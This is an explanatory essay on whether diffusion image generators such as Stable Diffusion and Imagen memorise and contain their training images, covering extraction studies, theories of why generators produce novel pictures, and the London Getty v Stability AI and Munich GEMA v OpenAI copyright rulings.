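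Google's Imagen produced copies more readily than Stable Diffusion. The same method found 23 copies when given the captions of Imagen's 1,000 most duplicated training images. That rate of 2.3% is not comparable with Stable Diffusion's 0.03%, because the Stable Diffusion search went much further down the list of duplicates. Better evidence comes from a test on unusual pictures, for which Nasr and colleagues picked the training images that CLIP placed furthest from their neighbours. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most unusual, each of which appeared only once in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual. Repetition therefore makes copying much more likely, but a model can also copy a picture it was trained on only as a single example.

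They also trained 16 small generators, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures. Here, a fixed cut-off was useless, because nearly all the "copies" within 0.05 were plain blue skies or green landscapes. They used a relative distance instead:

$$\ell(\hat x,x)=\frac{\ell_2(\hat x,x)}{0.5\times\text{average distance from }\hat x\text{ to its 50 nearest training images}}$$

Suppose a generated sky is 0.06 from its nearest training image and also about 0.06 from 49 others. Its score is 0.06 ÷ 0.03 = 2. Another generated picture is 0.07 from one training image and about 0.2 from the other 49, so it scores about 0.7. The lower score makes the second picture more suspicious, even though it is further from its nearest match.

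A search of about a million generated pictures recovered 1,280 different training images, or roughly 2.5% of the set. The size argument doesn't apply here, because the 25,000 pictures in each half take up 77 megabytes uncompressed, and generators for pictures of this kind typically have tens of millions of weights, which need more space than that. Spare capacity makes copying possible but doesn't determine how much occurs, since the networks had room for every picture and the search recovered only a small share of them.

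### Copies from later models

Developers responded by removing duplicates from their training data, which reduced the copying but did not end it. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4 with a method that needed far fewer runs of the network than the original search. Some of the copies came from systems trained on deduplicated data. Many were templates, such as the furnished room with a different carpet each time, and a filter for identical pictures would probably keep every version of that room.

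*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods relied on extra help, such as known captions, a searchable training set or several retrained models. Outsiders have none of this for the leading closed generators of late 2026, so the lack of a published list of copies from them is weak evidence that they contain none. The counts for older models are minimums, because each search covered only some captions and a limited number of pictures.

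### Why generators produce new pictures at all

The training loss doesn't reward originality. Suppose a network could reduce its loss on $n$ training images, $x_1$ to $x_n$, to the lowest possible value. A noised image is a known mixture of picture and noise, so predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean picture. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is a blend of the training images:

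$$\hat x_0=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_j\rVert^2/\,2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)}$$

The shares $s_i$ add up to one, and a training image gets a large share if the noised image $x_t$ lies close to a faded version of it.

Suppose the training set has two "images", the single numbers 1 and −1, and $x_t$ is 0.3. With a lot of noise left ($\bar\alpha_t$ = 0.5), their shares are 0.70 and 0.30, and the prediction is 0.40. With little noise left ($\bar\alpha_t$ = 0.9), the first share is over 0.99 and the prediction is 0.99. As the noise disappears, the share of the nearest training image approaches 1, so generation ends on a copy. A network that minimised its loss perfectly could only return training images, so a generator produces new pictures only because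 its network falls short of that minimum.

When the model is given a caption, the blend covers only the training images with that caption. If they are all copies of one photograph, the best prediction is that photograph, even when the input is pure noise. This explains why prompting with a distinctive name, such as Ann Graham Lotz, can reproduce one training picture. It also explains why the noise predictions for a memorised caption hardly depend on the starting noise, which NeMo uses as one sign of memorisation.

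In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2024), Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects whether a network copies its training images. They divided photographs of faces into two sets with no picture in common and trained a separate network on each. When the sets were small, each network reproduced pictures from its own set. With 100,000 pictures in each set, the two networks generated nearly the same face from the same starting noise, and that face was not a copy of any training picture.

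Since the two sets shared no photographs, neither network can have copied that face from a particular photograph. Both must have learned it from what the sets have in common. This is the best evidence that weights can hold general knowledge of faces without storing the individual photographs. But the pictures were small and all of one kind, so the figure of 100,000 does not apply to a generator that draws all kinds of images.

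*An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (2025), by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, examines the architecture. In a convolutional network, the output at each location depends only on the patch of the image around it, and the network treats every location the same way. Such a network can't compute the shares above, because they depend on the whole picture. At best, it can apply the formula to each patch separately, so different patches can end up matching different training images.

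The result is a mosaic that is new as a whole, although each piece resembles a piece of some training picture. With 100 training images and only four patches, there are 100 million possible mosaics. Kamb and Ganguli turned this into a formula that needs no training, and it predicted the individual pictures drawn by small trained networks very closely. It was less accurate for networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. Stable Diffusion has many of those layers, so the mosaic is at most part of the explanation for its images.

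In a third study, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Tony Bonnaire and colleagues found that a network starts to draw good pictures at one point in training and starts to copy its training images at a later one. The time taken to reach the first point hardly depends on the number of training images, but the time taken to reach the second grows in proportion to it. If a network began to copy 1,000 images after 50,000 steps, it would begin to copy 10,000 images after about 500,000. Developers who stop training between the two points get a generator that draws well and copies little.

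The first Stable Diffusion trained on most pictures in its collection once or not at all, so for a typical picture its training stopped long before the second point. But training returns to a picture repeated thousands of times as often as it would in a small collection. The theory therefore fits what Nasr and colleagues found, a general ability to draw combined with copies of a few repeated pictures. Bonnaire and colleagues did not study generators of this size, though, so the fit is only suggestive.

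### What the London court decided

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, for using millions of Getty's photographs in training. Before the trial ended, Getty dropped its claim about the training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about generated copies because Stability had blocked the prompts in question.

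That left a narrower claim about copyright. English law forbids anyone to import or distribute an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this definition even if they contained none of its photographs, because Stability had copied the photographs to make the weights.

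Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, so a downloadable file qualifies, but she rejected the rest of the argument in November 2025. She held that an infringing copy must be a copy, so it must have contained the work at some point. She relied on an earlier case about a memory chip that held a copy of a computer game for a fraction of a second and was an infringing copy only for that long. She found that the weights had never contained any of Getty's works and described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt over time".

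The High Court of Justice did not have to test that last point, because Getty had conceded it. The judgment records that both sides agreed the weights do not store the visual information in Getty's works. Getty also presented no evidence that the model had memorised any of them.

The technical evidence was less one-sided than the result suggests. Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to training images. The technical primer that both sides accepted explains that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual ones. The experts also agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images", but this does not rule out that they store a hundred images in some other form.

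The ruling is therefore narrower than its wording suggests. A photographer who could show that Stable Diffusion returns her picture when given its caption would have the evidence that Getty lacked. She could also accept the judge's requirement that a copy contain the work, and argue that the weights contain that one picture.

Getty did win a small part of the case, about trade marks. Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI* explains that early versions of the model sometimes produced images with Getty's watermarks on them. The trade mark finding depended on those images, so nobody had to locate a watermark in the weights.

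The same page reports that the judge gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on the copyright point. The hearing was due in November 2026. In *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the law firm Pinsent Masons is sceptical about how much the appeal can settle. If Getty keeps to its concession, the appeal judges will have to decide what "infringing copy" means, but the claim that the weights contain training images will remain untested.

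### What the Munich court decided

A week after the London judgment, the Regional Court in Munich ruled on a case in which the parties did dispute what the models contained. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which produce text. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT answered simple questions, such as a request for the lyrics of a named song, with long passages almost identical to the originals.

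OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns, not specific texts, and that GEMA would have to identify where in the model the lyrics were. The judges disagreed. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. Nobody has to find a separate block of data in the model, because the work can be physically fixed even if training has broken it up into parameters. The memorised lyrics are a copy because running the model makes them indirectly perceptible.

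German law allows some copying for text and data mining, which means searching large collections for patterns. The headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025) apply this exception to assembling the training data but not to the training itself. They also hold OpenAI responsible for what the model returns, though a user who deliberately provokes a copy may be responsible instead.

The judges ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on computers in Germany, as Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports. OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026), it told the press that the court misunderstood how the models work, because they do not store copies that anyone could simply retrieve.

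In another case, in July 2026, the same court ruled against the music generator Suno, which has to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the judges compared the model with a JPEG or MP3 file, which also keeps only an approximation of the original. The article describes the ruling as a direct contradiction of the London one. The two courts reached opposite results, but from different facts, because the London judge heard that the weights held none of the disputed works, while the Munich judges saw the model output the works in their case.

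Neither Munich case was about pictures, and the reasoning may be harder to apply to them. Anyone can compare two versions of a lyric word by word, but to compare pictures, someone has to choose a measure of similarity and a cut-off. Nasr and colleagues had to change theirs when the pictures were tiny.

### Two meanings of "contain"

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper defend a view close to the Munich court's in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024). They define a model as having memorised a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. Memorisation in this sense happens during training. The prompt only reveals it, so a model that has memorised a photograph contains it even if nobody ever asks for it.

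They conclude that such a model is legally a copy. In 1908, the US Supreme Court held that piano rolls were not copies because people could not read the music from them. The Copyright Act of 1976 abandoned that rule and also covers objects from which people can perceive a work only with a machine. People need a record player to hear the song stored in a record's grooves. Similarly, a JPEG file records how strongly certain wave patterns occur in each small square of a picture, rather than the colour of each pixel, and a program has to turn these numbers back into the picture.

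The opposing view is that being able to produce an image is different from storing it. A pianist who knows a song by heart can play it, but she is not a copy of the sheet music. Every byte of a JPEG file belongs to one picture, and deleting the file deletes only that picture, while the weights that produce a memorised portrait also draw other people. Researchers who tried to remove memorised photographs from a generator either left them recoverable or damaged its other pictures. The model also needs a prompt and noise to produce an image, so part of what makes the image could come from those inputs.

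The weights do differ from a JPEG, but mostly in how the information is arranged. A compressed archive of several pictures may also use the same bytes for patterns that the pictures share, and it still contains the pictures. The comparison with a pianist's memory is a weaker objection than it seems, because her memory, unlike the weights, can't be duplicated and sold as a file.

The point about the prompt and the noise is more serious because it exposes a weakness in any definition that relies on output alone. Kowalczuk and colleagues made Stable Diffusion reproduce each of 100 ordinary photographs by running a gradient search for long enough. If producing a picture from some input were enough to show that the weights contain it, they would contain those photographs too, and very probably photographs taken after the model was trained.

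Whether reproducing a photograph shows that the weights contain a copy depends on how much of the picture the input supplies. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" is 15 bytes long and the starting noise is random. Neither could specify a particular photograph, so the information that does has to come from the weights. The text embedding in the gradient search has 59,136 numbers, which take up about 237 kilobytes at four bytes each. That is six times the size of an average picture in LAION-5B, so the input could easily supply the whole photograph.

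One could measure the contribution of the weights by comparing two models, one trained with the photograph and one trained identically without it:

$$I=\log_2\frac{P(\text{photograph}\mid\text{prompt, trained with it})}{P(\text{photograph}\mid\text{prompt, trained without it})}$$

Suppose the first model returns the photograph in ten of 500 attempts (2%), just enough for Nasr and colleagues to flag it, and the second would return it once in $2^{8000}$ attempts. Then $I$ is about 7,994 bits, or roughly 1,000 bytes. The second probability is invented and would be too small to measure by counting pictures, but the example shows how a memorised picture can take up hundreds of times the 1.5-byte average without contradicting the size argument.

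The possible meanings of "contain" give very different answers for the same weights file:

| Picture | Can a person find it by inspecting the weights? | Does a short caption produce it? | Can a long search for an embedding produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz | No | Yes | Yes |
| A typical training photograph | No | No | Yes |
| A photograph taken after training | No | No | Very probably |

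If "contain" means that someone can find the picture by inspecting the weights, Stable Diffusion contains no training images, but by that definition an encrypted file of a photograph would not contain the photograph either. If it means that some input produces the picture, the weights contain practically every picture, whether or not it was used in training. Only the definition in the middle column distinguishes training images from others. By that definition, Stable Diffusion v1.4 contains at least a hundred or so of its training images and almost certainly not the great majority of them.

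In a footnote, Nasr and colleagues limit their claim to near-copies that a model produces when given suitable instructions. They note that experts disagree about whether this means the model "contains" its training data, and they take no position themselves.

The Munich judges required that a simple prompt produce the copy, and made an exception for users who provoke one. Cooper and Grimmelmann count reconstruction by any means, not only through ordinary use. The two standards give different results for a generator pruned with NeMo, because most of the original captions no longer produce the training photographs but the photographs can still be recovered. A photographer would have trouble proving under the Munich test that such a model contains her picture, although under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition the developer would still be distributing it.
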